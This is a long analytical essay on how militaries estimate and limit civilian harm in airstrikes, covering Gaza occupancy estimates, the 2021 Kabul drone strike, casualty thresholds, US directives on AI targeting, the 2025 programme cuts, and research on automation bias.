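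Pattern of life is a record of who uses a place and when, built by observing it over time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend it for finding gatherings of civilians. If nobody can establish a pattern for tents near a target, the analyst must assume that they are as densely occupied as a poor rural home. This is a good default because it treats an unobserved place as inhabited.

The longer observers watch a building, the less likely they are to miss children who live there. Suppose children come out of a house once every six hours on average, at random times. Someone who watches for five minutes has about a 99 percent chance of seeing no child. After eight hours the chance is still 26 percent, and after a full day it is about 2 percent. Real children keep more regular hours, so an observer would learn less from watching for eight hours overnight than for eight hours around a school run.

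### Estimating residents from their phones

Israel has reportedly used phone data to estimate how many people remain in buildings it plans to bomb in Gaza. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* describes the method, which works roughly like this:

1. The military divides Gaza into 620 sectors, each the size of several city blocks.
2. A program estimates how many phones are active in each sector from the signals that reach cell towers.
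3. It compares phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels to estimate what share of the residents remain.
4. Intelligence officers apply that share to the number of people who lived in the building before the war.

expected occupants = pre-war residents × share of the sector's residents thought to remain

If half the residents seem to have left, a building that housed ten people should contain five. Officers then use that number to judge whether the expected harm would be excessive.

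Just Security compares the method with a success from the Second World War, when Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate production at 246 a month. The true figure was 245, and spies had reported 1,400. But the mathematicians needed only a national total, whereas an officer planning an airstrike needs the number of people in one house.

If 80 percent of residents leave a hypothetical neighbourhood of 50 houses with ten residents each, the remaining 100 people average two per house. But if they have gathered in ten of the houses, with ten people in each, the other 40 are empty. The estimate of two per house is then wrong for every house, even though the neighbourhood total is correct.

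Strikes make this worse because an air force does not choose houses at random. If it wants to kill a man it believes is at home, it will aim at one of the occupied houses, so the estimate will be two people when the real number is ten.

The phone count can be wrong too. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) points out that cell towers give only an approximate location, and that power cuts and network damage stopped people charging and using their phones. If 40 percent of residents remain but half of their phones are off, the program's estimate will be 20 percent.

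In May 2024 Human Rights Watch also found data, apparently published by mistake, in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website. The population figures for the 620 blocks were consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the data. If it did use those figures for strikes, it would have undercounted children in particular, because more than a quarter of Gaza's population had been born in the decade since, according to Just Security.

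The estimate starts from the number of residents, so it would still include young children, who rarely carry phones. It becomes inaccurate when people without phones leave at a different rate from everyone else. If a father takes the family's only phone south to look for shelter, the program may count the household as gone while his children are still at home.

+972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (2025), citing two Israeli intelligence sources, reports that the army marked an area "green" when it thought no more than 20 percent of the population remained. One source, who had been in a part of Khan Younis marked entirely green on the evacuation tables, said many people were plainly still in their houses.

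In May 2025 an airstrike in Khan Younis hit the home of Alaa and Hamdi al-Najjar, both doctors. It killed nine of their ten children, and Hamdi al-Najjar died of his wounds days later. The army said it had targeted suspects and that Khan Younis had been evacuated. +972 Magazine doesn't establish what estimate the army made for that house. It reports that the bombing of one school killed three times as many civilians as the number of people the army had thought were there.

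In a statement answering the New York Times, the Israeli military (IDF, 2025) described its reliance on a neighbourhood's evacuation rate as "occasional" and called the published account partial and flawed. It said that it also uses visual surveillance and careful timing where it can, that no method is perfect in an intensive war, and that the law requires only the information reasonably available at the time. It accepted that in some phases officers had lacked the time or resources for certain checks, but denied that this broke the law.

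The military also said that its harm assessments had "high accuracy rates", but gave no figures. That claim is hard to reconcile with reports that it rarely counted the civilians its strikes had killed. Without those counts, officers could not have known how often a strike killed many more civilians than predicted.

Just Security accepts that a rough statistic may be better than nothing in an emergency, but objects on legal grounds to using one routinely when better evidence was available. Gaza is about 25 miles long, and Israeli drones watched all of it around the clock. A drone camera can't count people indoors, but it can show washing on a roof or children in a doorway, either of which should make an officer distrust a map that marks the area green. The objection holds only if a drone was available, which outsiders can't check for each strike.

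### Looking for children

The US casualty worksheet has no separate entry for children, so a school's pupils are counted in a single total with other civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that "no precise means exists to predict noncombatant demographics". A commander who reads an estimate of "30 by day" may have to ask whether those 30 civilians are office workers or 28 pupils and two teachers.

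A separate line for children on the worksheet would at least make somebody ask whether any are present. Children are less able than adults to understand a warning or run from danger, and planners can often predict where they will be. The argument for keeping one total is that the proportionality rule protects all civilians, and a separate count could suggest that an adult's death matters less.

Militaries have published very little guidance on checking for children before a strike. The published US method contains no procedure for recognising a child in aerial video, and there is little research on how often analysts manage to do so.

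Children are hard to tell from adults in overhead images because people cover so few pixels. If a camera is directly overhead and each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, an adult's shoulders are four or five pixels wide and a three-year-old's are two or three. Shadows help, because when the sun is halfway up the sky a shadow is as long as the person is tall, or about 17 pixels for an adult and nine or ten for the child. At noon in summer most of that difference disappears, and at night there are no useful shadows. Analysts can also compare a figure with a car or a nearby adult, or notice that it is playing. None of these methods helps them identify a baby in someone's arms, and a boy of 16 may look exactly like a man.

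Time of day is often a better clue than appearance. A strike beside an ordinary school is much less dangerous at night, when the pupils are at home, but a night strike on a house in the next street may endanger the same children. School hours also stop being a guide when displaced families move into the building. An Israeli strike on the Jabalia Girls School on 12 May 2025 killed 15 people, according to +972 Magazine. One survivor said the explosion woke him at one in the morning.

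Attacking someone at home is especially dangerous for their family. Human Rights Watch confirmed that Israel uses a tool that tracks phones and alerts operators when a person marked as a target enters a particular place. Media reports call it "Where's Daddy?" and say that the place is often the family home. Waiting until a man comes home makes it more likely that both he and his children will be there when the bomb lands.

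International law gives children some extra protection, but little of it concerns targeting. Article 77 of Additional Protocol I entitles them to "special respect" and the care they need, and requires warring parties to take feasible measures to keep those under 15 out of the fighting. It does not limit child casualties or require that children be counted separately.

The Safe Schools Declaration of 2015 is more specific about schools. It is a political commitment and creates no new legal duties. More than 120 states had endorsed it by 2025, but not the United States or Israel. Its guidelines ask armed forces not to use schools for military purposes. Under the guidelines, if an enemy does so anyway, an attacker should consider alternatives to striking, warn the enemy to stop unless circumstances rule that out, and take account of children's special protection. A planner who followed them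 would add a warning step that the law explicitly requires for hospitals but not for schools.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

A US drone strike on a car in Kabul shows that a force can watch a target all day and still fail to notice a family. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that an AI system flagged the car.

Three days earlier, a bombing at Kabul's airport had killed 13 American service members during the evacuation from Afghanistan. US forces expected another attack and were looking for a white Toyota Corolla. A Central Command strike cell in Qatar began following one, driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation.

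The watchers followed the car for about eight hours and thought they were seeing preparations for a bombing. They mistook a harmless computer bag for part of the plot and believed that Ahmadi was loading explosives, when he was loading containers of water. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, explained that establishing a pattern of life normally takes days or longer, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). In Kabul the force had little time and nobody on the ground to ask.

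Late in the afternoon, Ahmadi drove into the courtyard of his home. General McKenzie explained in a briefing that the force fired then because the car was stationary, which he said reduced the danger to civilians, and because observers had seen only one adult man approach it (CENTCOM, *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command*, 2021). To reduce that danger further, the crew set the Hellfire missile to explode inside the car. The missile hit at 4:53 p.m.

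Those precautions make sense for a car in traffic, but in this case they moved the strike from the street to a family's courtyard. East Idaho News' *US military admits it killed 10 civilians and targeted wrong vehicle* reports that the drone operators had watched the courtyard for no more than four or five minutes. They had almost no evidence about the house, although they had eight hours of evidence about the car.

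The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC, 2021) lists Ahmadi, three of his children, his cousin Naser and five younger children. Ahmadi's sons Faisal and Farzad were 16 and ten, and Hayat was two.

When Said's team reviewed the video, they saw a child in the compound two minutes before launch whom nobody had noticed at the time, CBS News reports. Said told reporters that the child's presence was "100 percent not obvious", even to an image analyst, according to The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike*. This is a reasonable defence of the people watching the screen, but also a strong reason not to treat an empty-looking courtyard as evidence that no children are there. Even a perfect observer would apparently have seen no child until two minutes before launch, and then only one of the seven,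 because the others were presumably indoors or out of view.

The Pentagon at first maintained that the strike had killed at least one member of Islamic State's Afghan branch and three civilians. On 17 September it admitted that all the dead were civilians. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023) describes 66 redacted pages of Central Command's investigation, which the New York Times obtained by suing. The pages suggest that the military knew more much earlier. The Dallas Express reports that a frame-by-frame review showed within hours that at least three children were dead, and that an officer told two senior commanders. Later that day Central Command publicly called the reports of civilian casualties unclear.

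Said's team interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part in the operation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Said found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence, and called the strike an honest mistake caused by a breakdown across the whole process. He identified confirmation bias as the main psychological cause. Once the strike team suspected Ahmadi, it saw each of his errands as further evidence against him.

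Said recommended adding someone to the strike team to argue against the prevailing view. He also wanted a review of how strike cells check for civilians, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). The added team member should help prevent mistakes like the misread computer bag, if that person has enough authority to delay a strike. This would help less when children are present but nobody can see them, so the review was probably the more important recommendation.

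He also called the strike very unusual and warned against drawing conclusions from it about other drone attacks. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues instead that the errors raise questions about the programme's basic methods. The time pressure in Kabul was exceptional, but drone crews commonly have to infer a stranger's intentions from silent overhead video.

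### The last look and the power to abort

The last look is a check of the target area, immediately before a weapon leaves the aircraft, for people who have arrived since civilian harm was estimated. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call harm estimates "perishable" because new arrivals can make them out of date. For example, an estimate of zero civilian harm made at noon may be useless at four, when children come home. Everyone involved needs to know who can stop the attack.

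Before release, the crew can abort a strike simply by not firing. After release, an operator can usually steer a laser-guided missile away from people by moving the laser spot to empty ground, if there is any within reach, but a bomb that follows fixed satellite coordinates will normally continue to them. A child running at three metres a second can cover 90 metres during a 30-second flight, so somebody has to check a larger area than the explosion will reach.

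Israel has published examples of the procedure working. In one recording, described by All Israel News, a voice reports a child outside, 40 metres away, and then calls "Cease! Cease!" Military spokesman Daniel Hagari later said, in a statement carried by Israel National News, that Israel aborts attacks "when we see unexpected civilian presence". The recording is good evidence that someone present could stop a strike. But the military chose which recordings to release, and they don't show how often anyone checked for civilians.

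A rule to abort a strike when civilians appear can protect them only if someone is watching the target, and other accounts suggest that in Gaza often nobody was. Just Security reports that officers very rarely seem to have gathered extra intelligence on civilians at the time of a strike. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that some attacks went ahead without a real-time check that even the intended target was in the building.

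Somebody was watching before the Kabul strike, and two minutes would have been enough time to hold fire, but they did not recognize that a child was present. A final check for civilians works best when one person has no other task and can stop the strike on a suspicion, without first having to prove that a few pixels show a child.

### Warning the residents

An attacker can also ask civilians to leave. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The IDF says it warns civilians through leaflets, radio broadcasts, social media messages and calls to the occupants of individual buildings. It has also used "roof-knocking", in which a small munition hits the roof before the main bomb, though it says the law does not require this.

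The military says it does not have to give a warning when a militant might escape or when there is too little time, for example because an enemy attack is imminent. The first exception covers most strikes on individuals, so families are more likely to get a warning when the target is the building than when it is a man who lives there.

For a warning to work, people have to receive it, believe it, be able to move, and have somewhere safer to go. The attacker then needs to wait and check that they have left. On 13 October 2023 Israel told everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. According to Human Rights Watch, they had no safe route and nowhere safe to shelter. The organisation's later report, *Hopeless, Starving, and Besieged* (2024), criticises the whole evacuation system and describes the result as forced displacement. The Israeli military says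 its calls to evacuate were meant to protect civilians and that Hamas used force to try to stop people leaving.

People who stay after a warning are still civilians, and the attacker must still count them. An evacuation order gives officers a reason to expect empty houses, and a map showing no active phones can seem to confirm this, but the phones may be inactive because the power is out. The people most likely to remain are those who can't easily travel, such as elderly or disabled people and small children with nobody to take them.

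After the strike on the Jabalia Girls School, the army phoned to tell people to leave because it was going to bomb the building again. A survivor told +972 Magazine that they had to leave burned and wounded children behind, and that some of the victims were still alive then but were dead when they came back.

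## Legal advice and the authority to approve a strike

After analysts estimate who is near a target, a military lawyer reviews the proposed strike, and a commander then approves or refuses it. Neither normally repeats the earlier checks. For the suspected launcher, the lawyer would receive the identification and the evidence for it, the result of the no-strike check, the proposed weapon and fuse, the casualty estimate, and a statement of what the attack should achieve.

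The lawyer has to say whether the attack would be lawful if those facts are right. That depends on whether the launcher is a military objective, whether there is a feasible way to spare the clinic, whether the expected harm would be excessive, and whether the rules of engagement let this commander decide. A good lawyer will also ask how old the video is. But lawyers seldom have their own intelligence, so the quality of their advice is limited by the quality of the information in the package.

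An officer's decision to approve a strike can depend on whether he knows that civilians are present. In 2017, a bombing in western Mosul killed 105 civilians along with two snipers. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. According to Defense Daily, the officer who approved the strike, Brigadier General John Richardson, did not know that more than 100 civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that if Richardson had known, he would have judged proportionality very differently and refused the strike.

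### Advising and deciding

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to military commanders, and US policy has a similar rule. The commander decides whether to approve a strike. A US commander can in principle reject the lawyer's advice, but would be accountable if the strike turned out to be unlawful.

People on the operations floor can find it hard to distinguish legal advice from the decision whether to strike. On 7 October 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, an armed Predator drone found the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, getting into a car in Kandahar. Peter Gersten, who headed the Predator operations cell, told Defense Daily that Lieutenant General Chuck Wald wanted to fire. A Central Command lawyer in Florida objected that four unidentified people were with Omar. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards but could not prove it, and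 Omar drove away.

Gersten remembers the lawyer forbidding the shot. Seymour Hersh reported in the New Yorker that month that General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, had decided not to fire because his lawyer did not like the strike. If Hersh was right, the lawyer advised and the general decided, as they were supposed to, but it must have looked like a veto by the lawyer to the officers watching the car.

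The doubt about the four people was a good reason to treat them as civilians. The strike could still have been lawful, since killing the Taliban's leader might have justified four civilian deaths. The rules of engagement may have been stricter than the law, as they often are.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has complained about lawyers of this kind. In February 2025 he removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want lawyers acting as "roadblocks". The Omar case partly supports his complaint. But a lawyer who expects to be punished for slowing a strike may also stop asking how old the video is, and in a case like Mosul, asking that could be the most useful thing a lawyer does.

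### How a number sends a decision upward

Several months after Omar escaped, Central Command held a conference to set limits on civilian casualties in advance. Gersten said the numbers were meant primarily for lawyers and other "second guessers". If the limit had been six, Wald could have counted four possible civilians and fired. The casualty threshold therefore began partly as a way to give commanders more freedom to strike, although people usually describe it as a restraint on them.

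In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the limit was 30 expected civilian casualties. The military later named this limit the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, and it varied with the target. For example, Gersten said it was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. For much of the Obama administration, it was zero for most targets. A commander who expected to exceed the limit had to ask a higher authority, which in some cases was only the head of the air operations centre.

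A case goes to a higher authority if the casualty estimate is high or the target is sensitive. US targeting doctrine treats some targets as sensitive because an attack could have serious political consequences or release something dangerous, as with a foreign leader's residence or a chemical weapons plant. The combatant command sends these cases to Washington, where the Joint Staff and other agencies can comment before the Secretary or the President decides.

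The threshold only determines who decides whether to approve an attack. If it is 10 expected civilian casualties, an attack expected to cause 12 goes to a general, who could lawfully approve it if the target were a launcher about to fire on a city. The local commander would decide on an attack expected to cause three, and should refuse it if it would serve no military purpose.

The threshold also applies to each strike separately. A hundred strikes with nine expected civilian casualties each would put 900 civilians at risk without any request for higher approval. Staff who want a quick answer have a reason to keep adjusting the inputs until the estimate falls just below the threshold.

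If a school is misrecorded as a barracks, the strike may not meet the threshold for referral to a more senior commander, so the most junior commander allowed to approve it decides. Senior officers could therefore miss the strikes they most need to question, because the faulty records make those strikes look low-risk.

Even when a case is referred to a senior officer, that officer may add little scrutiny. Gersten, who was later a deputy commander in the war against Islamic State, recalled waking General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for a limit of 15. Austin told him to do what he thought best, "100 times out of 100". This is one officer's memory, and he may have asked only when his case was strong, but it suggests that the call had become something of a formality when time was short. Gersten added that discussions could take hours when there was time for them.

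### Why the Pentagon dropped the threshold

The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. Its spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that the military had not found the values "either effective or useful". He gave no data and said it was generally not practical to produce statistics on how well a particular estimation tool reduces civilian casualties.

Some officers had other reasons to dislike the limits. David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, argued that a limit of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and prolongs the war, giving a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. He is right about the law, but his argument is mainly against setting the limit at zero, and a commander could keep a limit but raise it. Gersten thought that a fixed number could not allow for the confusion and speed of combat.

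Sarah Holewinski, then at Human Rights Watch, called the threshold a "forcing mechanism" because it made commanders discuss how much civilian harm was acceptable before a campaign began. Chris Woods, the director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians. That is plausible, but the effect of the limits is hard to separate from the effect of the kind of fighting. The US relaxed its rules at the end of 2016, during the battle for Mosul, and deaths would probably have risen in such a dense city under any limit.

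Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official who advised the Dutch organisation PAX, had also criticised the threshold, saying that a limit based on predicted deaths served little purpose because the Pentagon never checked those predictions against actual deaths. Larry Lewis of the research group CNA, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, replied to Howard that measuring how well the tools performed was practical and necessary. If they are right, the Pentagon removed the threshold without fixing the problem that made it unreliable.

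The casualty threshold in the 2015 estimation method therefore reflects older doctrine. A president or commander can still set a limit for a single operation, but rules of engagement are usually secret, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the second Trump administration lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force, according to current and former national security personnel.

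### Israel's limits after October 2023

Israel reportedly kept numerical limits on expected civilian deaths but raised them. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian harm. For others, the limit was sometimes five deaths and rarely ten or more.

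According to the same investigation, a second order the next day allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, equivalent to 25 strikes at the limit of 20. The military dropped that daily cap two days later. Senior commanders also approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians each. In November 2023, the military halved the limit for strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat.

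+972 Magazine had reported similar numbers in April 2024. Its sources said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter and, on several occasions, more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

The Israeli military acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October. It said its methods had remained lawful, and that the war was hardly comparable to others because of the scale of Hamas's attack, Hamas's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. Responding to the reports about junior fighters, the military said it assesses the expected advantage and harm for each target individually and does not strike when the harm would be excessive.

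The Israeli limit of 20 was lower than the American limit of 30 in 2003, but it reportedly covered low-ranking fighters, for whom Gersten said the American limit was typically zero, and it applied during one of the most intense bombing campaigns in decades. The main factual dispute is whether officers treated 20 as the point at which they had to ask for approval, or as the number of civilians they could kill for any fighter. 20 as a threshold for approval is compatible with the individual assessments the military describes, but a standing permission to kill that many would replace those assessments with a fixed number. It is hard to see how the death of a junior fighter could regularly justify 20 civilian deaths.

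### Human judgment and Directive 3000.09

A commander can personally approve a strike while relying on software for most of the reasoning behind it. The main US policy on human control of weapons, Directive 3000.09, was not written to address this problem. Its 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

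The Pentagon has never set a fixed meaning for "appropriate". In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. This flexibility is reasonable, because a ship's gun shooting down incoming missiles can't wait for a lengthy review. But it also means that an officer could call almost any amount of review appropriate.

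The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Most of these weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected and doesn't need this approval.

It is unclear whether the directive covers software like Maven, which only recommends targets. The Department of Defense excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which seems to exempt a program that draws yellow boxes but does not fire weapons. But the department's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out potential targets to operators and ranking the ones they have selected. The Pentagon's dictionary also counts related equipment as part of a weapon system. A lawyer could therefore argue that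 Maven becomes part of a weapon system when it passes a target directly to the software that controls artillery.

The directive's exclusion probably covers Maven. If the directive did apply, Maven would still avoid the senior approvals as long as operators chose the targets. But the military would have to test it under realistic conditions, certify its operators' training, and make its technologies and data sources transparent to, and auditable by, the relevant personnel. That last requirement would help an analyst find out why the software flagged a truck. Other rules may impose similar requirements.

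On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The directive had last been updated in January 2023, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The deadline fell on 3 September 2026, but there appears to be no public confirmation that the Pentagon issued a new version.

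The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. Bloomberg saw the unpublished text and described it in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes current systems in which a human initiates actions, and future ones in which AI initiates them while a human monitors. It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This can be consistent with the doctrine, which describes AI initiating actions only in future systems.

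### The civilian-harm programme

Garlasco believed that a broader approach, civilian harm mitigation, had replaced the casualty threshold. Under this approach, specialists study the civilians in an area before an operation, advise during it and investigate afterwards. In August 2022, the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by September 2025.

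A department-wide instruction followed in December 2023, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued another instruction in July 2024. Congress had required such a policy, and work on the first instruction began under the first Trump administration, as Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict points out. Congress also required the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained and supported specialists in the regional commands.

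ProPublica reported that these specialists were meant to work inside targeting teams, mapping where civilians were and analysing the risks in more depth than a casualty worksheet allows. In the launcher example, an adviser might know that the clinic has started keeping patients overnight, or that families have moved into the warehouse, but the commander would still make the decision.

According to the Pentagon's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), Central Command brought two kinds of analyst into its targeting process for Operation Poseidon Archer, its strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. One kind studied the civilian environment, and the other formed a "red team" to challenge the prevailing view. The Air Force's inspector general had recommended something similar after the Kabul strike. The Pentagon does not say whether the analysts stopped or changed any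 strikes.

The programme had problems before it was cut. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that 15 parts of the Defense Department had trouble hiring qualified people. The steering committee did not name the offices responsible for the plan's actions until December 2024, more than two years after the plan began. Even so, by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four.

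### The cuts of 2025

In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed major changes to the programme. Ismay and Khan report in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that officials told staff in March that the policy office and the centre would close. The centre survived, but its staff fell from about 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. The Department of War calls this a reduction of about two thirds, but by its own numbers it is 78 percent.

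Hegseth had asked the combatant commanders whether to cut 65 percent of the programme's staff and keep the work going, keep only a small office in Washington, or end the programme. Defense One (2026) reports that nine chose the 65 percent staff cut. The commanders responsible for nuclear weapons and cyber operations rejected all three options and asked to keep the full programme.

The eventual cuts went deeper than the option most commanders had chosen. In an April 2026 letter, Senator Luján and other senators cited a report that staff at the combatant commands had fallen by more than 90 percent (Office of Senator Luján, 2026). Allam reports that Central Command's team shrank from 10 people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts. Defense One puts the full team at 16. The two counts may be from different times, or one may include vacant posts.

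The Pentagon has made only a brief public case for the cuts. An Army official described the centre's move into another part of the Army as streamlining, according to *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025). In its annual report, the Department of War attributes the reductions to changed priorities and says the centre retains critical skills. The Joint Staff lists stronger content on civilian harm among the main changes in the April 2026 targeting doctrine, which suggests the Pentagon has not abandoned the idea of limiting such harm. Hegseth made a broader argument in September 2025, when he told senior officers that he wanted to end overbearing rules of engagement and give fighters more lethality and authority.

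Lawyers, intelligence analysts and certified harm estimators already share this work, but each has a different main job, and none is primarily responsible for knowing how civilians in the area live. Another adviser could take on that responsibility, though the role may only add another meeting.

Wes Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist who advised the centre, told Allam that the military had finally been getting serious about reform with the programme. Another Army official called the reorganisation "strategic sidelining". The centre still ran a certification course in June 2025 and studied the lessons of that spring's strikes in Yemen, so a critic's description of what remains of it in The Intercept (2026) as "a shell on paper" with no real mission is a bit too strong for 2025. But courses and studies don't replace having an adviser present before a strike.

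Officials at the Joint Staff and combatant commands also told the inspector general that the cuts reduced readiness and increased the risk to US personnel and their missions. These officials help run the wars, so their concerns are harder to dismiss as humanitarian lobbying. Former officials told Allam that the full programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year, but it is much less certain that it would have prevented the strike on the school in Minab.

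Congress required both the policy and the centre, which has also led to a legal dispute. The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with the policy. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader that the department was breaking the law, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. The Pentagon's policy chief told the inspector general that reviews were under way and rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance. As of April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a final decision on the programme.

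Neither side has published figures showing how many civilians the advisers protected. Measuring this would require consistent records of expected and actual harm, which Garlasco and Lewis had wanted for years. The programme was building a database of civilian harm that was due to go into use on 1 October 2025, but the Pentagon ended its funding before then.

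## How well people review machine recommendations

Analysts who accept or reject the software's flags are there partly to catch its mistakes. To do that, they need information that doesn't come from the software, enough time to use it, the skill to interpret it, and the freedom to say no. If any of these is missing, the others may not help much. For example, an analyst may recognize a flagged object as a crane truck from a clear radar image, but still let the strike go ahead because a superior wants every flag approved.

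*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a pattern in which AI also determines which options a commander gets to consider.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make a person doubt it. It can cause errors of commission, when someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, when people reject a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgment.

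A person can accept a wrong answer from software without being biased. If the software is right 95 percent of the time and the analyst has no other information, following it is reasonable, even though it will lead to a mistake one time in 20.

In 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three American and British airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to both machine and human failures, including an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. The batteries also had few real missiles to find. Brookings cites nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the war. A system that wrongly flagged one flight in 1,000 would have produced 41 false alarms, compared with nine real attacks.

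In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses Patriot and AEGIS to show how an organisation's procedures can encourage over-reliance on automation. Its other cases focus mainly on users, for Tesla's driver assistance, and on design, for Boeing and Airbus cockpits. In the aircraft case, interfaces contributed to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, which is a reason not to rely on training alone.

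### Experiments on aircraft, drones and gunmen

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. Participants had seven or ten seconds. They first answered on their own, then usually received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

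People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those with some background, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much. That may be right, but changing an answer isn't always a mistake. In the practice rounds, the average participant identified 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to want advice.

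In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier experiment who were about the same age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent. Among only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting for factors such as age and practice scores.

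The cadets did much worse at accepting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that they rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1 percent. The size of the problem is unclear, because the totals suggest that these figures include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant, who then had nothing to change. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as they were during practice, they would have needed correcting in about 60 of the roughly 260 trials with correct advice. They switched their answers in about 30, so by this rough estimate they rejected half of the corrections they needed.

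Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain why the cadets followed bad advice less often. But cadets differ from the public in many ways, and the public did the task three years before the cadets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

Other people have been far easier to sway. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) told 135 participants that they were operating an armed drone. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

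The robot's opinions were random, though it described itself as fallible. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time. Accuracy fell from 72.1 percent for their first answers to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed. People who changed their minds were no more confident afterwards than before, so they seem to have deferred to the robot without being persuaded.

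Australian researchers got nearly the opposite result. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers short videos of a person approaching friendly troops, carrying a rifle or a camera, for example. The trainees had to decide whether to shoot. Some videos had AI-style labels, which were sometimes wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly.

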